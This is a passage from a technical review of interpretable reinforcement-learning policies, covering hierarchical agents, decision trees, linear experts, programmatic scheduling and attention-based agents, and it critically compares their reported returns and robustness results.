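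Neither control has a high-level policy that chooses subgoals, yet each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks comes from exploration. They cite a 2008 analysis by Jong and others that reached a similar conclusion about earlier hierarchical agents in simpler tasks. The evidence is strong, but it doesn't make hierarchy redundant, because only HIRO did well in all four tasks.

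HIRO also benefits from using separate networks for its two policies. In an ablation, Nachum and colleagues merged them into one network with two sets of outputs, and performance dropped. It also dropped when they merged the networks of the two flat controls, with the largest drops in HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Dividing an agent into modules therefore seems to help it learn, even when the modules don't pass a readable subgoal between them.

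These results suggest that an agent can use readable subgoals without performing worse in this kind of task, but that the subgoals' readability does not cause the agent's better performance. Nachum and colleagues studied only a few hierarchical designs and did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) also found that modules improve exploration, in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moves around a small grid and must keep four internal quantities, comparable to food and water, near a set level. The modular version has one Q-network per need, adds up the four networks' values for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. An observer can therefore see which actions have high values for each need. The baseline is a single DQN with the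 same number of weights, about 1.09 million.

The DQN needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the modular agent did equally well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one module pursues its own need, it takes the agent to places the other modules would not have visited. The modular agent also learned faster. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the four quantities at a value the agents had never seen. The DQN lost control of the other three and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The comparison controls for network size but not for the reward. Each module learns from the reward for its own need, while the DQN receives only the combined reward, so part of the modular agent's advantage may come from having more information.

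### Evolved pipelines and frame skipping

A two-part agent can also use one part to process images and the other to choose actions. In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, Custode and Iacca (2022) built Atari agents from a vision module and a decision tree. The vision module has a few image filters, each of which finds one object and outputs its coordinates. The tree receives only these coordinates. An earlier agent similarly passed the positions of selected image patches to a small controller. In Boxing, the best tree has a single test, which compares the boxers' vertical positions to choose between a punch and a step up.

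Custode and Iacca trained both modules by evolution instead of gradients. They kept one population of vision modules and one of trees, tried them out in pairs, and scored each module by the best result it achieved with any partner. They ran this five times per game, with and without *frame skipping*, in which the game repeats each action for an unpredictable number of frames. Then they tested the best agent from each run on 100 new episodes:

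| Game | Pipeline, no frame skipping | Pipeline, frame skipping | Best published black-box score, frame skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.00 | −6.97 | 21.00 |
| Bowling | 220.20 | 189.68 | 260.00 |
| Boxing | 92.78 | 48.59 | 100.00 |

Custode and Iacca's pipeline does clearly worse than black-box agents in all three games with frame skipping, the harder setting and the only one where both have scores. Even its best single runs reached only 7.42 in Pong, 196.53 in Bowling and 75.37 in Boxing. Custode and Iacca describe their results without frame skipping as comparable to those of black-box agents, but that comparison favors the pipeline because the black-box scores all come from the harder setting.

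The perfect score in Pong may also overstate the tree's skill. Without frame skipping the game is deterministic, so the "new" episodes may have been very similar to the ones used in training, and a tree could win by exploiting one fixed sequence of play. With frame skipping, it would have to react to wherever the ball is. The published trees use only current positions and have no memory, so they can't tell which way the ball is moving. Restricting the trees to input that hides this information may explain part of the drop in performance. Custode and Iacca attribute the drop to the added uncertainty and suggest using trees that can represent it.

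Short trees aren't always easy to understand. One test in the Pong tree compares a vertical coordinate with a horizontal one. If the horizontal coordinate belongs to the player's paddle, which never moves sideways, the test just compares the vertical coordinate with a fixed value, but a reader has to work that out.

### Modules that follow instructions

*Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest advantage for a modular agent in new surroundings. The agent carries out written household instructions in simulated rooms. A controller divides the instructions into segments and labels each with one of eight subgoal types, such as "go to", "pick up" or "clean". Each type has its own network, which acts until it outputs a stop signal. The labels are readable and determine which network is in control.

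This agent did not learn by reinforcement. Corona and colleagues trained it to imitate expert demonstrations, and people had already divided the training instructions into labelled subgoals. The baseline is a single network that imitates the same demonstrations. These figures are averages over three seeds:

| Test | Single network | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subgoals, familiar rooms | 69% | 68% |
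| Separate subgoals, new rooms | 46% | 57% |
| Subgoals completed in full tasks, familiar rooms | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Subgoals completed in full tasks, new rooms | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The two agents did about equally well on individual subgoals in familiar rooms, but the modular agent was 11 percentage points ahead in new rooms. Most of this lead comes from two of the eight subgoal types. The modular agent succeeded at cleaning objects 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the other agent, and at switching things on or off 73% of the time, compared with 42%. It did worse on "go to" subgoals, succeeding 14% of the time compared with 23%.

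The modular agent's lead disappears in full tasks. In the subgoal test, the researchers move the agent along the expert's path to the start of the subgoal, so earlier mistakes don't matter. In a full task the agent has to get there itself, and the modular agent is worse at walking to places. Mistakes also accumulate, as they did when Kohler and colleagues trained small policies to copy an expert.

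The modular agent also had more weights and more training than its baseline, because each of its eight networks started as a copy of the trained single network and was then trained further. A single network of the same total size, trained for equally long, would have been a fairer baseline. Corona and colleagues found another gain on a type of task left out of training, in which the agent moves two objects instead of one. The modular agent completed 37% of individual subgoals in familiar rooms and 24% in new ones, against 29% and 13% for the single network. These results are only a reason to run a similar test with reinforcement learning.

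### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Some recent two-part agents that use language subgoals are trained at least partly by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Flat Policies* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced HiRoC, a robot controller made from two large pretrained networks. A planner takes the camera image and writes the next subgoal, such as approaching a can of soup or lifting it. An executor turns the image and the subgoal into movements. The subgoals are commands that the executor has learned to follow, unlike the reasons that some agents generate for their actions.

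On ten tasks with different objects, HiRoC succeeded in 96% of test episodes, compared with 92.6% for a version without the planner. At 50 episodes per task, that is a difference of 17 successes out of 500. Training was also less stable without the planner. Kong and colleagues say that subgoals matter more for long tasks and tasks about spatial relations, but they report this comparison only for the object tasks. The planner also learned from extra annotated data, so the two-part structure may not account for all of the gain. On tasks that vary the goal, HiRoC scored 84.4%, below the 90.6% of a flat agent trained only on demonstrations.

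HiRoC also shows that a readable interface can make training harder. The executor had learned from complete instructions and performed badly when it first received subgoals. Kong and colleagues had to train it on demonstrations divided into subgoals before reinforcement learning began, and without this step its final performance remained unsatisfactory. During reinforcement learning, they trained only the executor, which people can't read, and kept the planner fixed because changing its subgoals would have disrupted the executor again.

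*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) has a better-matched control. Its agent discovers its own subgoals, each defined by a test of only a few screen features. One test checks only whether the player is in a certain part of the screen, so the same subgoal works in many rooms. The control agent discovers subgoals and trains in the same way, but it counts a subgoal as reached only if the whole screen matches almost exactly. The agent with selective subgoals had the best final performance in all three test domains, beating the control, an ordinary flat agent, and a flat agent that seeks out novelty. The last comparison matters because Nachum and colleagues had found that flat agents with good exploration could usually match two-part agents.

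The subgoal "the player is here" is easier for a person to understand than a match over thousands of pixels. It also performed better in this case, probably because leaving out irrelevant detail improves both readability and performance.

*SCOPE* (2025) directly compares more and less readable subgoals in a two-part agent that plays a text game about crafting items. In one version, a language model provided the subgoals, which were often hard to interpret. In the other, the researchers wrote a procedure that produced fully explainable subgoals, which raised the success rate by only 2%. They could write this procedure because the game is simple, and they warn that in more complex settings the language model's subgoals may be the only practical option.

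## Benchmark comparisons of trees, simple experts and programs

In most of the agents described so far, people can read a map or a subgoal, but a neural network still turns it into an action. Other designs build the policy itself out of parts people can check by hand, such as yes-or-no tests and short formulas. These policies can leave little or none of the difficult work to later layers, so they seem the most likely to lose performance.

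### Training a tree by reward

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and ends at a *leaf*, which specifies an action. Most reward-based training makes many small changes to a policy's numbers, but a small change rarely alters the result of a yes-or-no test. In cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, a tree might test whether the pole leans right by more than 0°. If the pole leans right by 2°, raising the threshold to 0.1° doesn't alter the result, so it provides no information about whether the change was an improvement.

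Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with soft tests, which send a share of the decision down each branch. The share that goes to the "yes" branch is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x - \varphi)}}$$

where *x* is the list of input features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the test is. The tree averages the action probabilities of its leaves, weighted by these shares.

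An invented cart-pole tree has one test and two branches. The "yes" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "no" leaf with probability 0.1. The test gives a weight of 1 to the pole's lean in degrees and 0.8 to its angular speed in degrees per second, with α = 1 and φ = 0. If the pole leans 2° to the right but is swinging back to the left at 4° per second, the weighted sum is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, which gives a "yes" share of 0.231. The probability of pushing right is 0.231 × 0.9 + 0.769 × 0.1 = 0.285, so the agent will probably push left, which sensibly slows the pole's swing. Raising the threshold φ by 0.1 would lower the 0.285 by about 0.014, and small changes like this show which way to adjust the threshold during training.

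After training, Silva and colleagues *harden* the tree. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight and becomes a yes-or-no question, and each leaf keeps only its most likely action. In the example, the test becomes "does the pole lean to the right?" The answer is yes, so the hardened tree pushes right, although the soft tree gave left a probability of 0.715. The push speeds up the swing, and the pole may fall over on the other side.

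Hardening can change the action even if every test uses a single feature. Suppose a test gives 60% of the weight to a leaf that pushes right with probability 0.55, and 40% to a leaf that always pushes left. The soft tree pushes left with probability 0.67, but the hardened tree goes to the first leaf and pushes right.

Silva and colleagues also checked which training method suits a soft tree. In a toy problem with four states in a row, they gave the leaves suitable values and calculated where each method's updates would push the threshold. Q-learning's updates vanished at five thresholds, only one of which was the best, 2.5. The updates of a policy gradient method vanished only at 2.465, so the team trained its trees with PPO, which is also a policy gradient method.

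### What hardening did to the returns

They compared the trees with neural networks on cart-pole, on landing a spacecraft, on a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires, and on a StarCraft II mini-game in which three units hunt for enemies. They also trained *rule lists*, which are trees where every "yes" leads straight to an action. For each design, the table gives the average return of the best size they tried:

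| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Soft rule list | Hardened rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

The soft trees matched or beat the networks in all four tasks, but people can read only the hardened trees. These performed about as well as the networks in cart-pole and wildfire tracking, and worse in the other two tasks. Silva and colleagues' claim that the hardened trees are competitive with the best network therefore holds for two of the four tasks.

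They also report that hardened trees did up to seven times as well as ordinary trees that copied the best agent's recorded decisions. The sevenfold figure comes from cart-pole, where the ordinary tree scored 66.3. They claim a threefold improvement on lunar lander, but the scores there were −88 and −280.9, and a ratio of two negative scores means very little.

The wildfire tree shows why readability is useful. It never moves south or east, and only checks how far away the fires are to the north and west. This works because both fires in the simulation always spread from the southeast to the northwest. Anyone who reads the tree can see that it would probably fail if a fire spread the other way, which they couldn't tell from its return of −36.4.

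### Trees that stay hard during training

If conversion causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to train the tree in the form it will be used in. Paleja, Niu and colleagues did this in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* for tasks where an action is a continuous number, such as a steering angle. Each test in their tree is a yes-or-no question about one feature, and each leaf holds a linear formula, such as "accelerate by 0.1 times the gap to the car ahead".

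During training, the agent acts on the tree's hard tests, but the method computes each correction as if the tests had been soft. In the cart-pole example, the agent would push right and receive the resulting reward. The correction could then raise the weight on angular speed above the weight on lean, and the test would check speed instead of lean. Training can therefore change which variable a test uses as well as its threshold, and the rewards always come from the tree that people will read.

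Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on two standard control tasks and four driving simulations, with five seeds each. Their results include a closely matched comparison of direct training with conversion. The trees in the last two columns have exactly the same number of weights, and their leaves use all the features:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened after training | Hard throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
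| Inverted pendulum | 1000.0 | 84.0 | 1000.0 |
| Lunar lander | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 |
| Lane keeping | 469.7 | −39,826.4 | 476.6 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1243.8 | 639.6 | 1248.6 |
| Figure-8 | 1010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 |

The hard tree performed about as well as the soft one in every task, so hard tests did not limit the return. Converting a soft tree to a hard one after training severely reduced performance in most tasks. This suggests that the poor lunar lander score of Silva and colleagues' hardened tree was due more to the conversion than to the limits of a small tree.

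The paper's headline result is that trees scored up to 33% higher than neural networks in driving. The 33% comes from the multi-lane ring task, where the best tree scored 1280.8 and three networks with 221, 3,266 and 83,458 weights scored 646.4, 1239.5 and 1011.9. The tree beat their average by 33% but the best of them by only 3%. In the other five tasks, the best tree and the best network were within 2% of each other. The reduction in size is more impressive, since the winning tree has 269 weights, about 1/310 as many as the largest network.

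Paleja and colleagues also varied how many features each leaf could use. On lunar lander, the return fell as leaves used fewer features, from 300.5 with all of them to 275.8 with three, 258.4 with two and 190.1 with one. On the multi-lane ring, trees with one, two or three features per leaf all scored higher than the tree with every feature, which needs 2,189 weights. The shorter formulas probably rule out some of the better policies on lunar lander, while on the ring they probably help training get closer to the best policy the tree can represent.

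### A router and eight formulas

Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, in *SMOSE* (2025), replaced the tree's questions with a contest. Their policy has eight *experts*, each a linear formula that turns the state *s* into an action, and a *router* that gives every expert a linear score. The expert with the highest score acts alone:

$$\pi(s) = \theta_m s, \qquad m = \arg\max_k\, (\Theta s)_k$$

Here θₘ denotes the weights of expert *m*, and Θ those of the router. An extra term in training spreads the work among the experts, because the router might otherwise use only one or two of them.

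In Reacher, one of the tasks, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. After dropping the small weights, Vincze and colleagues give expert 8 a score of −2.6*y* + 10.3*d* and expert 2 a score of −3.5*y* + 8.3*d*, where *y* is the target's vertical position and *d* is how far the fingertip is above the target. With *y* = −0.1 and *d* = 0.1, expert 8 scores 1.29 and expert 2 scores 1.18. If the fingertip is also horizontally aligned with the target, expert 8 has the highest score of all the experts and applies a torque of 4.4*d* = 0.44 to the second joint.

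Vincze and colleagues trained the policy with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions, on six simulated robots. They used ten seeds and a million steps per run. The critic, which estimates Q during training, is still a neural network, but the agent doesn't need it in order to act. They compared the result with policy networks of three sizes, also trained with SAC. The small network has about as many weights as SMOSE uses for one decision, and the medium one about as many as SMOSE has in total:

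| Task | SMOSE | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4224 | 2967 | 4021 | 4358 |
| Hopper | 2816 | 3076 | 3224 | 2636 |
| Ant | 3245 | 4163 | 4894 | 5255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7310 | 7214 | 8992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 |

SMOSE beat the medium network only on Walker2d. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it earned 62% of the large network's return. Three of the ten Ant runs ended unusually badly, which pulled down the average. On HalfCheetah, the medium network did much better than SMOSE with about the same total number of weights, so size alone doesn't explain SMOSE's lower return. Vincze and colleagues emphasise that SMOSE beat PPO in five of the six tasks, but the PPO scores come from a published benchmark of a different training method, so the comparison gives little evidence about how readability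 affects performance.

SMOSE outscored the earlier readable policies in five tasks, with the exception of Swimmer, where two kinds of evolved program reached about 280, far above SMOSE and every network in the comparison. A readable policy can evidently do very well on Swimmer, and SAC seems to hold the other agents back there. However, Vincze and colleagues read the rival scores off published plots, and their table lists the same score and spread for one rival on both Ant and HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error.

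### A neural network that chooses the formula

Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, kept the linear formulas but did not require the choice between them to be readable. They started from the observation that many ordinary networks already consist of linear formulas. A common type of unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any one input, some units are on and the rest are off, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. But such a network can use too many formulas. A small network controlling a simulated robot cheetah used about 950 different ones in 1,000 steps.

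Their design, HyperCombinator, limits the policy to 8 or 64 formulas, and a neural network picks one at every step. The three controllers therefore differ mainly in who can follow the choice of formula:

| Controller | What chooses the formula | Formulas available |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-control tree | Yes-or-no tests on one feature each | One per leaf, 2 to 16 with linear leaves |
| SMOSE | The highest of eight linear scores | 8 |
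| HyperCombinator | A neural network | 8 or 64 |

On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the interquartile mean of normalised returns was 0.81 with 8 formulas, 0.85 with 64 and 0.87 for ordinary SAC. The 95% intervals of the 8-formula version and SAC don't overlap, so the 8-formula version's small loss is probably real. The 8-formula version was at most 3% worse than SAC in 57% of the tasks, and the 64-formula version in 78%.

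The effect on sample efficiency depended on the task. When a simulated humanoid had to stand up, both versions reached their final level several million steps before SAC. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that reusing a few formulas in many states helps the agent learn. But when a four-legged robot had to cross four mazes, HyperCombinator needed more experience than the ordinary agent and failed more often. It trained with smaller batches in the mazes, which may have contributed.

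A person can see which formulas the agent uses, but not why it switches between them. In one maze, it alternated between two formulas to walk straight and between two others to turn. A feature with a weight of zero in the current formula can still determine the action if the network used it to pick that formula. In the control tasks, this network has three layers of 1,024 units, while the ordinary SAC policy has two, so the agent has more weights than its baseline.

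HyperCombinator with 8 formulas lost about 7% of SAC's score, while SMOSE, also with 8, lost 38% on two of its tasks. The papers use different benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in choosing when to switch formulas. If so, HyperCombinator performs well partly because it leaves that choice unreadable.

### Copying a network or learning from reward

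Kohler and colleagues tested small policies of many more sizes and forms than these papers did, so their study is the broadest test of whether returns must fall as policies become easier to read. The answer depended on the task. All of their policies were copies of trained networks. A successful copy proves that a good small policy exists, so restricting policies to that size and form need not lower returns much. It doesn't show how easily an agent could have found that policy from reward alone. An unsuccessful copy proves less, because the copying method may have failed to find a good small policy that exists.

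Training a small policy to copy a network optimizes the wrong objective when the policy can't reproduce everything the network does. The corridor game has eight situations. A copy that agrees with the expert in seven of them, but turns right on square 2 before it has the ticket, walks back and forth forever. A copy that is wrong on squares 4 and 5 without the ticket agrees in only six, but it earns the full return because the player never gets into those two situations. For this reason, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, argue for training readable policies by reward. This makes it possible to find the best policy of the readable kind, though training may still get stuck on a worse one.

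Wabartha and Pineau's experiments on the cheetah task support this. They trained networks with 32 hidden units to copy a successful SAC agent from a million recorded observations. The copies predicted the agent's actions increasingly well, but their returns never got much above 100. Training them on states they had reached themselves didn't help. Networks with only 4 hidden units, trained by reward, reached about 385 to 430, and HyperCombinator with 8 formulas scored above 800.

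Paleja and colleagues got better results from copying. On the inverted pendulum, trees that learned only from an expert's recorded decisions scored 155.0, while trees that also learned from states they had reached themselves scored 776.6. In the figure-8 driving task, the second kind of tree averaged 1113.8, the highest of any agent in the study. These results suggest that copying can work very well if the training data covers the right states, and that a poor copy is not evidence against readable policies.

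### Programs that schedule jobs

A program can combine tests and actions more freely than a fixed tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) proposed writing policies in a small programming language designed for the task. There are far too many possible programs to search blindly, so they had a person supply a *sketch* that limits the program's form.

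Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, applied the idea to job-shop scheduling. A factory has several jobs, each a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and each machine handles one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their method, ProRL, doesn't assign operations directly. At each step, its program picks one of five rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". The entire language is

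$$E := h \;\mid\; \text{if } B \text{ then } E_1 \text{ else } E_2, \qquad B := w \cdot (1, c_1, \dots, c_5) > 0$$

where *h* is one of the five rules and *c*₁ to *c*₅ are named quantities. These are the balance of load between machines (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations available (AO), the balance of remaining time between jobs (JD) and the balance of the shortest remaining operation times (ST). ProRL found this program:

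```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0:
    job with most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    job with fewest operations remaining
else:
    shortest processing time
```

If all five quantities are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining.

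ProRL starts with a random program and makes several altered versions, for example by replacing one branch. For each version, it searches for good weights with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the weights affect the result and uses it to pick the next weights to try. It then keeps the best program and repeats. It doesn't need a trained network to copy or a program sketch.

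Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about depth, the number of tests that a program can apply in sequence. If *V*\* is the value of the best policy and *V*ᵖ that of the best program of depth *d*, then

$$|V^*(s) - V^{p}(s)| \le \frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\, c^{\,d}$$

The constants *L* limit how fast the optimal values can change between neighbouring states. The constant *c*, which is less than 1, is the factor by which every test must shrink the region of states it divides. With *c* = 0.5, each extra level halves the bound.

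Such a small *c* isn't realistic here. The proof measures a region by its diameter, and cutting a five-dimensional cube in half reduces its diameter by only 8%. Four cuts along different sides, the maximum depth in the experiments, reduce it by 37%. The bound also becomes infinite without discounting (γ = 1), and the scheduling objective has no discounting. The theorem compares the program with the best way of choosing among the five rules using the five quantities, but the best possible schedule may require a decision that none of the rules would produce.

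The experiments are more informative. Hu and colleagues report how much longer each schedule takes than the best one known. These are averages for four groups of problems from a standard benchmark:

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO network choosing rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Best direct neural scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 6.50% |
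| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 19.18% | 14.87% | 12.70% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 11.86% | 7.08% | 6.70% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 1.70% |

The PPO network is the closest baseline because it chose among the same rules as ProRL. It trained for 10,000 episodes, but ProRL beat it in all 16 groups of problems from two benchmarks, even with only 100 episodes. Training ProRL for 100 episodes took under a minute, while training PPO took more than an hour. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. PPO has to use that reward to estimate how good each intermediate state is, while ProRL only compares whole programs by their final result.

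ProRL came first in 3 of the 16 groups, but networks that build or improve schedules directly, without the five rules, usually did better. On the largest problems, ProRL also beat a conventional solver, which had an hour per problem and ended 3.90% above the best known schedule.

ProRL trains a new program for each problem and reports the result on that same problem. The scores therefore measure how well it searches, not whether a program works on new problems. Picking rules at random 10,000 times and keeping the best schedule would be a useful control. The paper includes an agent that picks rules at random, but doesn't report the best of many attempts.

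### Transparent but hard to read

A person can work out by hand what any of these policies will do in a given state, except for the chooser in HyperCombinator, without necessarily understanding the policy. Participants in a study by Silva and colleagues could trace a small cart-pole tree, but some of the trees that Paleja and colleagues fitted to an expert's decisions have 256 leaves. These large trees were among the worst performers. On the inverted pendulum, a tree with two leaves and 17 weights got the maximum return of 1,000, more than six times the score of the 256-leaf tree.

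*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) lists a complete policy for a task with two input variables, *x* and *y*. The policy consists of twelve points, each with one formula for the horizontal step and one for the vertical step. The agent uses the formulas of the point nearest to its position. The list contains 70 coefficients, and a reader can easily look up any of them but needs a plot to see where the agent is going.

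The eight experts of SMOSE show that even a short formula can be hard to interpret. Each formula sets torques at the arm's joints, and the same torque can move the fingertip up or down depending on how the arm is bent. Yet Vincze and colleagues describe several experts as moving the arm towards the target or away from it. Their printed formula for expert 1 turns the first joint in the direction of the target's horizontal position, but their text describes a strong push in the opposite direction.

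The most readable version of a design often doesn't score best. On lunar lander, the tree that slightly beat the largest network has eight leaves, each of which uses every feature to control two engines, with 165 weights in total. A version with one feature per formula has 69 weights and is much easier to follow, but it scored 190.1, compared with 300.5 for the eight-leaf tree.

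## Tests in changed environments: selected patches and named concepts

A readable policy can depend on something that holds only during training, as the wildfire tree did when it never moved south or east. To see how much this matters, researchers change the environment after training and measure the return again without retraining the agent. They have tested agents that select a few image patches and agents that decide from a list of named objects.

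### How AttentionAgent selects patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that discards nearly all of the image. AttentionAgent shrinks each image to 96 × 96 pixels and slides a 7 × 7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. For each patch, it computes a key and a query of four numbers each. The patches then "vote" for one another:

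$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{K Q^{\top}}{\sqrt{147}}\right), \qquad v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{ij}$$

K and Q contain the keys and queries, with one row per patch. The number 147 is the count of colour values in a patch. Each row of A sums to 1, so each patch distributes a total weight of 1 among all the patches, including itself. A patch's importance, *v*, is the total weight it receives.

In an invented example with three patches, each key and query is a single number, and the scores are not divided by √147:

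| Votes from | Key | For grass (query 0) | For road edge (query 1) | For turn marker (query 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Road edge | 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
| Turn marker | 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| Total | | 0.29 | 0.67 | 2.04 |

An agent that keeps two patches would keep the turn marker and the road edge, but AttentionAgent keeps ten. It discards their contents too and passes only the row and column of each patch's centre to an LSTM controller with 16 units, so the controller receives 20 numbers from an image of 27,648 numbers. The other 519 patches can affect the action only through their votes.

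This design can keep a change in the image from reaching the controller. If a new shade of grass raises the query for grass from 0 to 0.5, the votes shift, but the same two patches are selected and the controller receives the same input. If the query rises to 3, the grass gets the most votes and replaces the road edge in the selection.

Gradients are of little use for training this selection, as with the yes-or-no tests in a tree, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the same ten patches selected. Tang and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs only the total reward. It creates 256 random variants of the agent around a current best guess, runs each one for several episodes, and moves the guess towards the variants that scored well. It also tracks how every pair of weights should vary together, which is feasible because the agent has only 3,667 weights.

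Evolution needs a lot of experience. In the driving task, each round tested 256 variants for 16 episodes each, a total of 4,096 episodes. The agent reached the required score within 1,000 rounds, or about four million episodes. Tang and colleagues compare the agents' scores, not how much experience each agent needed, so their results provide little evidence about how the bottleneck affects sample efficiency.

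### Colours, bars and walls

In CarRacing, the agent steers a car around a random track seen from above. It loses 0.1 points per step and can earn 1,000 points by covering the whole track. An agent solves the task if it averages at least 900 points over 100 episodes. AttentionAgent scored 914 despite discarding most of the image.

Tang and colleagues then tested the trained agents in three altered versions. They randomly shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars on both sides of the screen, or placed a red blob ahead and to the right of the car. These are the means and standard deviations over 100 episodes:

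| Agent | Weights | Original | New colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 4,733,485 | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| World model, evolved | 4,733,485 | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

AttentionAgent lost 5% of its score with new colours, while PPO lost 42%. With the bars, AttentionAgent lost 2% and PPO lost 29%. The blob hardly affected either agent, so Tang and colleagues' statement that the baselines fail is too broad. The spread of 464 in PPO's scores with new colours suggests that it drove well with some colours and failed completely with others.

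In DoomTakeCover, the agent must dodge fireballs in a 3D room and earns one point per step survived, up to 2,100. Here the only baseline in the changed versions is the world model:

| Agent | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Floating text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |

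Scores vary widely between episodes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to fireballs that approach from outside the agent's view. An average over 100 episodes is more stable, with a standard error of about 60 points for AttentionAgent. Its loss of 191 points with higher walls is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, while the loss of 90 with floating text could easily be chance. The world model's collapse is far too large to be chance. But these spreads cover only episodes played by one trained agent, so they don't show whether another training run would produce an equally robust agent.

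### A fake lane, a cat and noise

AttentionAgent failed under other changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane in a different colour beside the real one, the agent attended to the fake lane, crossed into it and drove there. The controller receives only the positions of the selected patches, not their contents, so it cannot tell which lane they belong to.

They also replaced the grass with YouTube videos. The agent then failed to drive, and in one example it stopped while attending to a cat with a white belly. With random noise as the background, the agent attended only to the noise and scored −58. An agent that never reaches a new piece of track scores −100 over 1,000 steps, so a score of −58 means the agent covered about 4% of the track.

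Training from scratch on the noisy background raised the agent's score to 452 with 5 patches, 577 with 10 and 660 with 20, but solving the task requires 900. The agent still attended only to noisy patches, never to the road. It had apparently learned to steer away from the noise, so more patches would have helped by showing it more of the area to avoid. The highlighted patches accurately showed the controller's input, but anyone who assumed the agent was driving towards them would have been wrong. Tang and colleagues report no scores for the other agents on video or noise, so it is unclear whether the bottleneck made these failures worse.

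They chose the tests in which the agent succeeded so that each change would leave the task and its critical information intact. They acknowledge that these changes suit attention-based methods, and that their agent might do as badly as others, or worse, if the important objects themselves changed.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of selecting patches, because PPO has about 120 times as many weights as AttentionAgent and was trained with gradients instead of evolution. The two world-model agents show how much training alone can matter, since they have the same architecture. The one in the first row, whose image module was trained to redraw the whole picture, scored 166 with the bars. The other, whose parts were all evolved for the driving task, scored 675. A small evolved controller without the voting step would have been a closer baseline for AttentionAgent.

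### From objects to actions

The fake lane fooled AttentionAgent because its controller gets positions without knowing what they belong to. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead give the agent names. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, work in three steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as class, size, colour, and current and previous position.
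2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree uses the relations, and if necessary the properties, to choose an action.

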